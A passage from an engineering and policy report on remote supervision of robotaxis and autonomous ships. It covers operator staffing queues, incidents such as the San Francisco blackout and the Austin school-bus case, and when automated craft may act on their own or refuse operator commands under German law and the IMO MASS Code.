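That works only if the cars request help in perfect rotation. Several may request it at about the same time, and at other times none will. A standard queueing model shows what happens if each car requests help at random times and interventions vary in length but average 1 minute.

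| Cars per operator | Requests that find the operator busy | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 12 s |
| 6 | 44% | 38 s |
| 9 | 66% | 1 min 23 s |
| 11 | 79% | 2 min 9 s |

One person can just manage 11 cars according to the formula, but four requests in five have to wait. Whether this is acceptable depends on where the cars are stopped, since a two-minute wait that is a nuisance in a parking bay could be fatal on a level crossing.

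The model is still too optimistic because it assumes that the cars' problems are unrelated. A power cut, a sudden fog bank or a software fault can stop a whole fleet at once. If all 11 cars need help together, the last one waits 10 minutes, a delay that averages from ordinary days would not show.

At sea, the formula can greatly overestimate how many ships one operator can supervise. If a ship needs help once every five hours on average and each intervention takes 10 minutes, the fan-out is 31. But if two ships raise alarms together, each with four minutes to spare, and each decision takes three minutes, the second decision comes two minutes too late. With only six such ships, there is a 15 per cent chance that another will need help during any 10-minute intervention. A ship's automation therefore needs a safe default action even if its operator is busy for only a small part of the day.

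Fan-out also assumes that a craft will alert the operator when it needs help. If the automation can fail without detecting the failure, the operator has to keep checking every craft in turn. If each check takes 10 seconds, a round of three ferries takes 30 seconds, so a hazard that leaves only 20 seconds can begin and end in a collision between two checks of the same ferry. This may partly explain why nobody in Cheng and colleagues' experiment took over in time when they had three ferries, 20 seconds and no warning. For unannounced failures, an operator can supervise only as many craft as they can check within the time a hazard allows, with enough time left to respond.

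Intervention time should include the time the operator needs to understand the situation, and the operator may need extra time to resume an earlier task after an interruption. Needless interventions matter too, because in Bogg and Birrell's set-up each false call would occupy a second operator, who would then be unavailable to a car that was really stuck.

Sharing craft between operators shortens waits. In the model above, a car waits 38 seconds on average when two operators supervise six cars each, and 15 seconds when they pool all 12 and whoever is free takes the next request. However, the free operator may never have looked at that car before and may need longer to understand the problem. Pooling therefore suits cars that have stopped safely and can wait while someone reads the scene. For a ship in a developing encounter, it is usually better to leave the decision with the operator who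 has been following it and pass that operator's other ships to a colleague.

A control room should set its staffing by working out how long the second and third craft in the queue can safely wait, then test that staffing level with simultaneous alarms and with failures that trigger no alarm. The four experiments provide only part of such a test, and none used real craft.

| Study | Participants | Setting | Craft per person | Did the automation make a mistake? |
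|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 16 professional navigators and 16 gamers | Simulator | 1 or 3 ferries | Yes, it stopped in the path of a second boat |
| Arholm | 13 people with maritime experience, including students | Simulator | 1, 3 or 6 ships | A rudder failed, but nobody had to judge a wrong proposal |
| Bogg and Birrell | 24 people playing the part of operators | Videos of simulated drives | 3, 5, 7 and 9 cars | Yes, some stuck cars did not ask for help |
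| Andersson and colleagues | 15 Scania staff, mostly developers | Simulator | 10 trucks | No, the system reported the problems itself |

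## What do operating services and their incidents show?

Researchers can count every mistake remote operators make in a simulator because they set the task and record each answer. Robotaxi companies could do the same in real traffic, but most of what outsiders know comes from letters to a US senator, regulatory filings and incidents that someone else happened to record.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

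In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office's resulting report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, states that all seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

Waymo disclosed that it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which gave more than 400,000 rides a week. The 70 include its Event Response Team, so fewer may be free for routine questions. Half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need a local driving licence but not an American one.

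These figures set an upper limit on how much help the cars get. Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of 705,600 minutes a week, or less than two minutes per ride, so they cannot be guiding the cars most of the way. The limit is too high to establish how often the cars request help, because the figures are consistent with a one-minute request on every ride or on only one ride in a hundred.

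Waymo says its agents advise and do not drive. The one exception, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), is that some US staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, though Waymo said this had never happened outside training. Tesla's staff may drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

A car travels about 2 metres before it stops from 2 mph and nearly 11 metres from 10 mph, given the reaction time, link delay and braking assumed earlier for a car driving through a marked area. At 10 mph, each extra half-second of delay adds more than 2 metres. Tesla gave Markey neither an average nor a worst-case delay, so readers of his report can't calculate the stopping distance for its cars. If a remotely driven car hits something, investigators need to know the delay at that moment, which camera views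 the operator had, and whether the car's automatic braking was still active.

The companies that answered gave average one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Markey's office sees serious risks in this range and notes that each company seems to have set its own limit. This concern is reasonable for remote driving but less convincing for remote assistance, where the car is often standing still while it waits. Of the two best-documented failures, one involved answers that came minutes late and the other involved a wrong answer.

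### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Some of Waymo's cars asked an agent for confirmation before crossing junctions with dead traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a later filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) described how the trouble developed:

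| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Signals go dark, and the cars cross them without notable problems |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins returning cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the ride service |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. Some later accounts, including one from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), mistakenly give the number of stops as the number of stalled robotaxis, putting it at more than 1,500. Some cars stopped more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco pointed out. The total also includes stops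 in ordinary congestion, so waiting for an agent did not cause all of them.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written also on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo car had blocked its way. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A second queue had therefore formed at the hotline, and the people who knew which car most urgently needed to move could not get through.

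The queue for remote assistance does not explain every case of a car blocking traffic. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at about 2:20 pm, more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic.

Waymo has since told the commission that a sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, and that staff can mark a whole region as without power. The cars then need to request help less often. One entry changes the information the entire fleet uses to make decisions, and can replace hundreds of separate answers. It also leaves more decisions to each car's software. Police officers were directing traffic at some of the dark junctions, and a car that no longer requests help has to detect them by itself.

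### How a small change in demand creates a long queue

Waymo has not published how many requests its cars make or how long each one takes, so **the rates in this example are assumed**. Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour and each answer takes one minute. Then

staff busy = 3,000 requests per hour × 1 minute / 60 = 50

With 70 people on duty and requests arriving at random times, only about one request in 200 would have to wait. A large shared pool makes waits this rare, which is probably why such a service can seem generously staffed on an ordinary day.

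If every car asks twice an hour instead, the work needs 100 people. The 70 on duty can answer 4,200 requests an hour, but 6,000 arrive, so the backlog at first grows by 30 cars a minute. It doesn't grow forever, because a car that is already waiting does not ask again. It levels off when the cars still moving ask only as many questions as the staff can answer:

cars still moving = 4,200 / 2 = 2,100

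The other 900 cars then stand still for about 13 minutes each. Even if demand returns to normal at that point, the staff need about half an hour to clear the backlog. San Francisco received most of its reports of Waymo cars causing problems between 6 and 8 pm, after the company had suspended its service. A slowly clearing backlog would fit this pattern, but the cars also still had to drive through dark junctions to get off the streets.

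The example suggests that the day's total demand was not the problem. If all 7,000 crossings had required a one-minute answer and had been spread evenly from noon to 11 pm, they would have kept only 11 agents busy. The requests must have been bunched together, taken much longer than a minute, or reached a team that was already almost fully occupied. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and Waymo has not released the figures that would distinguish them. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of operators to cars or to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

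The order in which stranded cars are answered matters as well as the speed. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Answering the car at the front of such a group frees the ones behind it, but a car in the middle stays blocked even after it is answered. Serving cars strictly in order of arrival does not account for this. Waymo said at the hearing that it had created a kind of triage system for operational problems.

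From July 2026, California law also requires companies' hotlines to connect first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). This helps only if the operator can get the car moved. The fire department's deputy chief told the hearing that remote operators sometimes could not, and firefighters then had to move the car themselves.

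### A wrong answer about a school bus

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how a Waymo car failed to stay stopped for one.

Shortly before 8 am on 12 January 2026, the empty car met a bus picking up pupils on a street in Austin. The bus was facing the other way, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, and there was no crash.

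The car was behaving correctly until its software accepted a wrong answer from the agent, although Waymo told Markey the following month that the software can reject an agent's suggestion. The other companies gave him similar assurances. Markey's office asked whether the agent held an American licence and whether a slow link had delivered old information. Neither a missing licence nor a delay seems a likely explanation, because the agent was in Michigan and the bus was standing still with its signals on.

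The NTSB has not said what the agent could see. The lights may have been hard to make out on the screen. Four vehicles had driven past the bus before the agent replied, and someone watching them might have concluded that the signals were off. Both explanations are speculation, but the final investigation could test them by showing the same pictures to other agents.

The wording of the question may have contributed to the error. It asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" could mean either that it is some other vehicle or that the signals are off. Three buttons marked "signals on", "signals off" and "can't tell" would be clearer, provided the car keeps waiting if the agent chooses "can't tell". Waiting unnecessarily behind a bus delays the car by perhaps a minute, while passing it wrongly could kill a child, so it would be reasonable to require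 a second agent to confirm "signals off". This second check would add less protection than it appears to if both agents relied on the same unclear picture.

An agent who noticed the mistake would have had little time to correct it. A car that pulls away at 1.5 metres per second squared covers 20 metres in about five seconds, and reaction time and link delay would take perhaps two of those. In its account, the NTSB does not say whether the agent kept watching or had any way to stop the car.

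### Several causes for one kind of violation

Most of the known school-bus violations cannot be blamed on agents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, attributes an earlier series to software. After an update in the autumn of 2025, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a bus was in the bus's way, and the car moved off to clear the road. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour and finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. The report does not mention remote assistance.

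The wrong answer in Austin came almost two months after that correction. A car can therefore pass a bus because either its software or a person misjudges the situation, and a list of violations doesn't show which.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that by November 2026 NHTSA had opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the software fix. The query, which is not a finding of fault, will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is not public and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

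Most incidents came after the fix, but the number per month could still have fallen, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months and the later incidents accumulated over nearly a year. Even so, a successful fix should have left few incidents of that kind, so NHTSA has good reason to find out what caused the later ones.

The NTSB is investigating separately and did not give a probable cause in its preliminary account. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January 2026 that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, or until early 2027. The board has also been investigating an Austin incident on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026).

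### Why incidents do not give an error rate

The public record of what the agents did is thin even for these two well-documented failures:

| | Blackout, December 2025 | School bus, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent saw | Not public | Not public |
| What the car asked | Whether it was safe to proceed | Whether this was a school bus with active signals |
| What the agent answered | Not public | "No" |
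| How long the answer took | Longer than usual, but no figures are public | Not public |
| Whether the agent could undo the answer | Not public | Not public |

The most important missing figure concerns all the requests that led to no incident. An operator's error rate is

error rate = wrong answers / all answers

If each of Waymo's 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, the agents give 504,000 answers a week. At one request a day per car, they give 21,000, so the same number of wrong answers would mean an error rate 24 times higher. Both request rates are assumptions, and nothing the companies told Markey rules out either.

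The count of wrong answers is also incomplete. The Austin mistake was one of the easiest to discover because the bus had cameras to film vehicles that pass its stop arms. If an agent wrongly tells a car to cross a dark junction and no harm results, probably nobody outside the company will know. Keeping a car waiting for no reason is even less likely to appear in an incident report.

Published counts of stops are a poor measure of how often remote operators intervene. California counts a "stoppage event" only when a car cannot proceed without outside help for at least two minutes, so the count omits a question that an agent answers in 30 seconds. The count may also include cars that did not need the help they received. Waymo notes that only an expert review can establish whether a stopped car needed help.

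A remote agent can appear in a crash report without having made a mistake. A Waymo car was already braking when it struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. According to the NTSB, the remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

A company could measure its agents' error rate without publishing video of every request. Reviewers would take a random sample of answers, including those that caused no trouble, and judge each using the pictures the agent had and what the car recorded afterwards. If they checked 3,000 answers and found no mistakes, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 was wrong. They should sample questions about school buses separately, because a low error rate across all requests could hide a high one on the few that matter most.

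Shipping companies could do the same with the logs that the IMO's MASS Code asks them to keep. The code's minimum of 30 days is long enough to preserve evidence after a collision, but too short to measure rare mistakes on ships that may need help only a few times a day. A company would have to keep a running count of alarms, proposals and overrides even after deleting the detailed recordings. The count should include encounters in which the operator rightly did nothing, because without them nobody could calculate how often operators interfere with a sound plan.

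## When may the system act without the operator or refuse a command?

A craft can act to protect itself before anyone has agreed, or it can refuse its operator's order. The automatic engine shutdown on the cruise ship Viking Sky in March 2019 is an example of the first. Porathe argued in 2023, based on an interim report, that the crew should have had the option to defer the shutdown. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway* (2024) provides enough detail to test his argument.

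### Four seconds to save an engine

Viking Sky's four diesel generators powered the whole ship, including its propeller motors. Porathe assumed all four were running, but one was out of service.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:37 | Generator 4 gives a low oil pressure alarm, which clears within a minute |
| 13:45 | Generators 4 and 2 shut down |
| 13:56 | The engineers restart generator 2 |
| 13:58 | Generators 1 and 2 shut down, and the ship loses propulsion and steering |
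| 14:12 | The engineers begin pumping oil into the tanks under the engines |
| 14:22 | Generator 2 supplies power again |
| 14:37 | Both propeller motors are working, with the ship about its own length from grounding |

The tanks held too little oil, so when the ship rolled, the suction pipes drew in air and the pressure fell. The Norwegian Maritime Authority disputes some of the investigators' conclusions in its *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident*, but it agrees that a lack of oil caused the blackout.

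A button to defer the shutdown would have been very hard to use in time. The protection system waits four seconds after the pressure becomes critically low, so that a brief dip does not stop the engine. An engineer would have had to notice the warning, understand it and press the button in that time. About 50 alarms registered around the first two shutdowns, and those showing low oil pressure as the cause appeared some eight seconds after the shutdown alarms. The button could have helped only if the engineers had set it in advance, for example after 13:45, when generator 1 was the only one left.

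Viking Sky drifted towards the shore at about 4 knots, so every extra ten minutes of engine power would have spared it two-thirds of a nautical mile of drift. But running an engine without oil pressure can severely damage it. Although the automatic shutdown caused the emergency, it may also have prevented such damage. The engines were still fit to run, and restarting them saved the ship.

Adding oil was a better option for the engineers. The pump for clean oil could move 10 cubic metres an hour, or about 1.7 in ten minutes. Ten minutes after they began pumping, generator 2 was supplying power again. They had 13 minutes between the first shutdowns and the blackout, but they did not yet know the cause. They also no longer trusted the automatic level readings, which showed 1.9 cubic metres in one tank where a manual measurement found 3.0. When generator 2 stopped again that evening for the same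 reason, they added oil and had it running again in about five minutes.

Porathe is right that somebody should weigh an engine shutdown against the ship's position. But a screen that identified the cause and offered "pump oil into tank 2" would probably have helped this crew more than a button to defer the shutdown. The two could also be combined, with a short deferral keeping the last engine running while the oil arrives.

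Other automatic protections also caused problems for the ship that afternoon. The stabilisers retracted automatically when its speed fell below 6 knots, which made it roll more, and the crew later extended them again by hand. After the blackout, the propeller motors were liable to shut down from overspeed whenever waves lifted the propellers out of the water. The chief engineer controlled the motors manually to prevent this, and an electrician stood by to reset them. These overrides were sensible because a mistake, unlike a wrecked engine, would have been easy to correct.

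### A car that moved after a crash

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then pulled over with her beneath it, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph, according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. In a recall the following month, Cruise said the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, so it tried to move the car out of traffic.

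A remote operator could hardly have stopped this once it began. If the car sped up evenly to 7 mph and then slowed evenly, it covered the 20 feet (6 metres) in about four seconds. If an operator had already been watching and had reacted in 1.5 seconds, with a half-second link delay, firm braking would have stopped the car after about 4 metres. An operator who first had to connect to the car would have been too late to help.

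Requiring the operator's consent would have worked where a veto could not. After a collision that may have involved a person, a car could stay where it is until the operator approves the next movement. This would block traffic, sometimes needlessly, but moving could do far more harm. The rule would need exceptions, such as for a car that has stopped on a railway line or caught fire. The operator would also need to see the ground around and beneath the car, since approval based on an ordinary forward view would add little safety.

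### What a postpone button should show

Both protective actions were reasonable for the problem the software was handling, since low oil pressure threatens an engine and a stopped car obstructs traffic. The operator's job is to account for what the software left out, such as the rocks nearby or the person under the car.

For the engine, let g be the chance of grounding if it stops now. If it keeps running, let d be the chance that this wrecks it, s the chance of grounding if it survives, and w the chance of grounding if it doesn't. Running on is safer when

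(1 − d) × s + d × w < g

or, rearranged, when

d < (g − s) / (w − s)

If g is assumed to be 30 per cent, s 5 per cent and w 90 per cent, the engineers should keep the engine running only if the chance of wrecking it is below 29 per cent. If other engines can power the ship, g is hardly greater than s, so keeping the engine running gains little and the shutdown should normally go ahead. A protection system that treats each engine separately cannot tell these cases apart.

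Nobody can work through that formula in an emergency, but the screen can show what goes into it:

| What the operator needs to know | Engine shutdown near rocks | Pulling over after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of acting | Loss of propulsion, and the time until the ship drifts aground | Someone may be under the car |
| Harm of waiting | The engine may be damaged beyond use | The car blocks a lane |
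| Time left | Seconds until shutdown, and how long the engine can safely run on | Usually plenty, if the car stays still |
| How to reverse the choice | Stop the engine at once, or follow the steps to restart it | Stop again, though this cannot undo an injury |

The last row matters because a shutdown can be hard to reverse. To restart a generator for remote operation, Viking Sky's engineers had to reset the alarm at the engine, start the engine there, and also reset the alarm in the control room. Some attempts failed because they did these steps in the wrong order. A shutdown that takes four seconds to begin and many minutes to reverse is poorly suited to stopping first and resolving the problem later.

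The screen must also be readable. Viking Sky's alarm system registered about 1,000 alarms in the ten seconds after the blackout, without separating critical alarms from minor ones. Under the IMO's MASS Code, if practicable, one situation should produce only one alert, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and decide what to do.

Any postponement should end automatically and leave a record. Viking Sky's engineers had in effect been postponing a warning for two years. The low-level alarm for generator 1's tank was set at 4.5 cubic metres in February 2017 and at 3.0 by that July. On the day of the accident it must have been set below 2.3, because the system showed a level of 2.3 without an alarm. Any engineer on board could change the setting, and the system did not record who changed it or why.

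### When the order is the danger

Sometimes the operator is about to cause an accident. In the crossing example, own ship's software has detected that the other ship has slowed from 12 knots to 4, but the operator selects the 30-degree starboard turn from an outdated list. That turn would now lead to a near-collision, so the software would be right to refuse the command.

Now suppose that only the operator has heard the radio call. The operator orders own ship to hold its course, which is now safe. The software still uses 12 knots, so it predicts a collision and refuses the order, this time wrongly.

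That second case is the best argument for letting people have the final say. Software cannot reliably detect when it has missed something, and its confidence is no help if its inputs are wrong. It is also unfair to hold a ship's master responsible for a collision if the ship refused the order that would have prevented it.

However, a system that can refuse commands has advantages. A car detects a pedestrian beside it without any link delay, while its operator may be looking at a picture half a second old. An operator may also send a command to the wrong craft, and an intruder who breaks into the control room can send any command. Refusing is also easier than planning, because the software only needs to recognise that a particular movement would hit someone, not find the best movement.

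Authority could instead depend on time and circumstances, with the machine deciding when only seconds remain and the operator deciding when there are minutes. Porathe takes a similar view. He expects a mature ship to run under automatic control 99 per cent of the time, and he doubts that ships can meet a US admiral's demand that "AI warships must obey". If the link fails, the ship has to find a solution by itself, whatever the rules on authority are.

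It is difficult to ensure that everyone knows who is in charge at each moment. If authority passes to the ship 30 seconds before the last safe moment to turn, an order sent one second before the handover might arrive after it. The ship should therefore judge an order by when it arrives, and the operator's countdown should allow for the delay. Even then, the operator could lose authority while still explaining why the software is wrong.

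### Obey, ask again or refuse

When a safety check flags an order, the system can obey it, refuse it, or ask the operator to confirm it. The choice depends on how often the check is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 orders are dangerous, and that the check flags 9 of them and about 20 (2 per cent) of the safe ones. Suppose also that operators, when asked to confirm, withdraw 6 of the 9 dangerous orders and one of the 20 safe ones.

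| Response to a doubtful order | Dangerous orders carried out | Safe orders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 10 | 0 |
| Ask for confirmation | 4 | 1 |
| Refuse | 1 | 20 |

About two in three refusals would be wrong. Compared with asking the operator, refusing prevents three more dangerous actions but blocks 19 more safe ones. Refusing is better only if carrying out a dangerous command does more than about six times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

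For a stopped car, refusing a command that seems dangerous is very likely safer than obeying it, since blocking a safe command causes some delay, while carrying out a dangerous one could kill somebody. At sea, blocking a safe turn during a close encounter could itself cause a collision. This is a good reason for a stopped car to refuse such commands and for a ship to ask for confirmation once and then obey.

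Checks and confirmations also use up the operator's time. Rough estimates might be:

| Response | What has to happen | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Check and obey | The software simulates the order | Up to 1 s |
| Ask for confirmation | The operator also reads a warning and clicks again | About 5 s |
| Refuse with a reason | The operator reads the reason and chooses something else | About 15 s |

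The ship's operator, with four minutes to decide, can easily spare 5 seconds, or even 15. For the car moving at 10 mph, a refusal uses about a third of the 43 seconds available. At 120 km/h the operator has only 2.2 seconds, so there is no time for a confirmation. The software can save time by checking the options before the operator clicks and marking the unsafe ones.

A confirmation prompt must also give the operator specific information to consider, because people quickly learn to click through "Are you sure?" without reading it. A warning such as "passes 150 metres ahead; other ship reported at 4 knots" gives the danger and the information behind it. An operator who had missed the change of speed could withdraw the command, and one who knew the report was false could confirm it. Until the operator answers, the ship should continue with its present plan if it is still safe.

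The check should use different information from the planner wherever possible. If the planner produces a bad plan because a speed value is wrong, a check that uses the same value will approve the plan and may refuse the operator's correction. In a car, a separate sensor that detects only people or objects in the way could provide a simple check that does not depend on the planner's predictions.

### German law lets the car say no

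Since 2021, sections 1e and 1f of Germany's Road Traffic Act have covered vehicles that drive themselves in approved areas under a "technical supervisor", who does not have to watch them continuously. If a vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself into a minimum-risk condition, then propose possible manoeuvres and send the supervisor the data needed to judge them. The supervisor may approve a manoeuvre only if it would not endanger traffic.

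Suppose a van blocks the lane on a street with a solid centre line. The vehicle stops and proposes crossing the line, and the supervisor checks the oncoming lane before approving or declining. This is consent, which suits situations where the vehicle can safely wait.

The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre, which the vehicle must check before carrying it out. If the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, whether or not they are taking part in traffic, the vehicle must refuse it and go into a minimum-risk condition instead. It has no reason to refuse a manoeuvre that is unusual but doesn't endanger people.

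The vehicle cannot refuse a command to deactivate, which the supervisor or a passenger can give at any time. It then brings itself into a minimum-risk condition. Moving in a doubtful situation, however, requires both the supervisor's approval and the vehicle's own check. This arrangement is sensible for a car, which can usually stop safely within seconds.

The check works only for dangers the vehicle can detect, so it might not have caught a wrong answer like the one about the Austin school bus. Reaching the minimum-risk condition can also be dangerous. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian while moving out of the way.

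### The IMO code keeps a human master in charge

The MASS Code favours human authority much more strongly. It defines override as taking over control of functions under autonomous or remote operation. It calls for a simple, immediate means of doing this, with no exception for takeovers that the software classifies as unsafe.

The definition is narrower than the one this report uses for operators, because choosing another route or postponing a shutdown need not involve taking over control. A ship's system could therefore query a route the operator selects, as long as the operator can still take control directly. A design that also prevented the operator from taking control would be hard to reconcile with the code.

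The human in charge of a ship is the master, who may not be the remote operator. A ship has only one master at a time, though the role can pass to someone else during a voyage. The master may work ashore, but if anyone is aboard, the master should be aboard too. Companies should maintain the master's "overriding authority" and set clear lines of authority between crew and remote operators. If an operator ashore and a master aboard disagree, the master should prevail.

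Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, calls the master's ability to intervene "a hard condition", but the code is voluntary for now and uses "should" for this provision, as it does for the others. It also applies only to cargo ships, so it would not cover Viking Sky or the Trondheim ferry. The US Coast Guard published its own guidance on uncrewed vessels in June 2026, but according to the National Law Review, that guidance expressly does not implement the code.

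The IMO's safety committee next meets in December 2026, when it is due to set out how countries and companies will gather experience with the code. Work on the binding version should begin in 2028, and in the meantime it would be useful to record refused orders and postponed shutdowns. The IMO's Legal Committee has already concluded that ideas such as fault and negligence need rethinking where autonomous technology causes harm, a problem that would be much harder if the ship had refused an order from its master.

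### Small moves, approved in advance

Christensen and colleagues propose giving a ship limited authority to act before its operator is ready. After an alert, the ship may only hold position or choose a short manoeuvre of a type that people have already approved. It may never change the voyage plan, and the operator can take over at any moment. The milliAmpère trials tested this idea.

The proposed system is designed around a 2024 draft of the code, which called for navigation systems that people could override "at all times". The adopted clause omits those words and refers instead to override from places where people can control navigation. This probably makes little practical difference, because control must still be available immediately. Both versions require the master's approval for any change to the voyage plan, and the system complies by not changing the plan.

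Under the proposal, the ship may act without approval but must yield to joystick commands. This is almost the reverse of the German arrangement, in which the car must request approval before doing anything doubtful but can refuse a dangerous manoeuvre. Both arrangements make sense because a car can usually wait for an answer, whereas a ship may have to act before anyone has understood the problem.

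Approving manoeuvres in advance limits the damage a bad choice can do, but does not prevent bad choices. It works best for small vessels at low speed, since a large cargo ship cannot stop quickly or hold position at will.

Engine protection could use the same principle. Engine makers could test how long an engine survives a loss of oil pressure and approve one short delay to the automatic shutdown, perhaps a few seconds, for the last running engine when the ship is near land. The ship would apply the delay automatically, so nobody would have to find the right button within four seconds. It would also start the oil pump and alert the engineers, who could still stop the engine at once.
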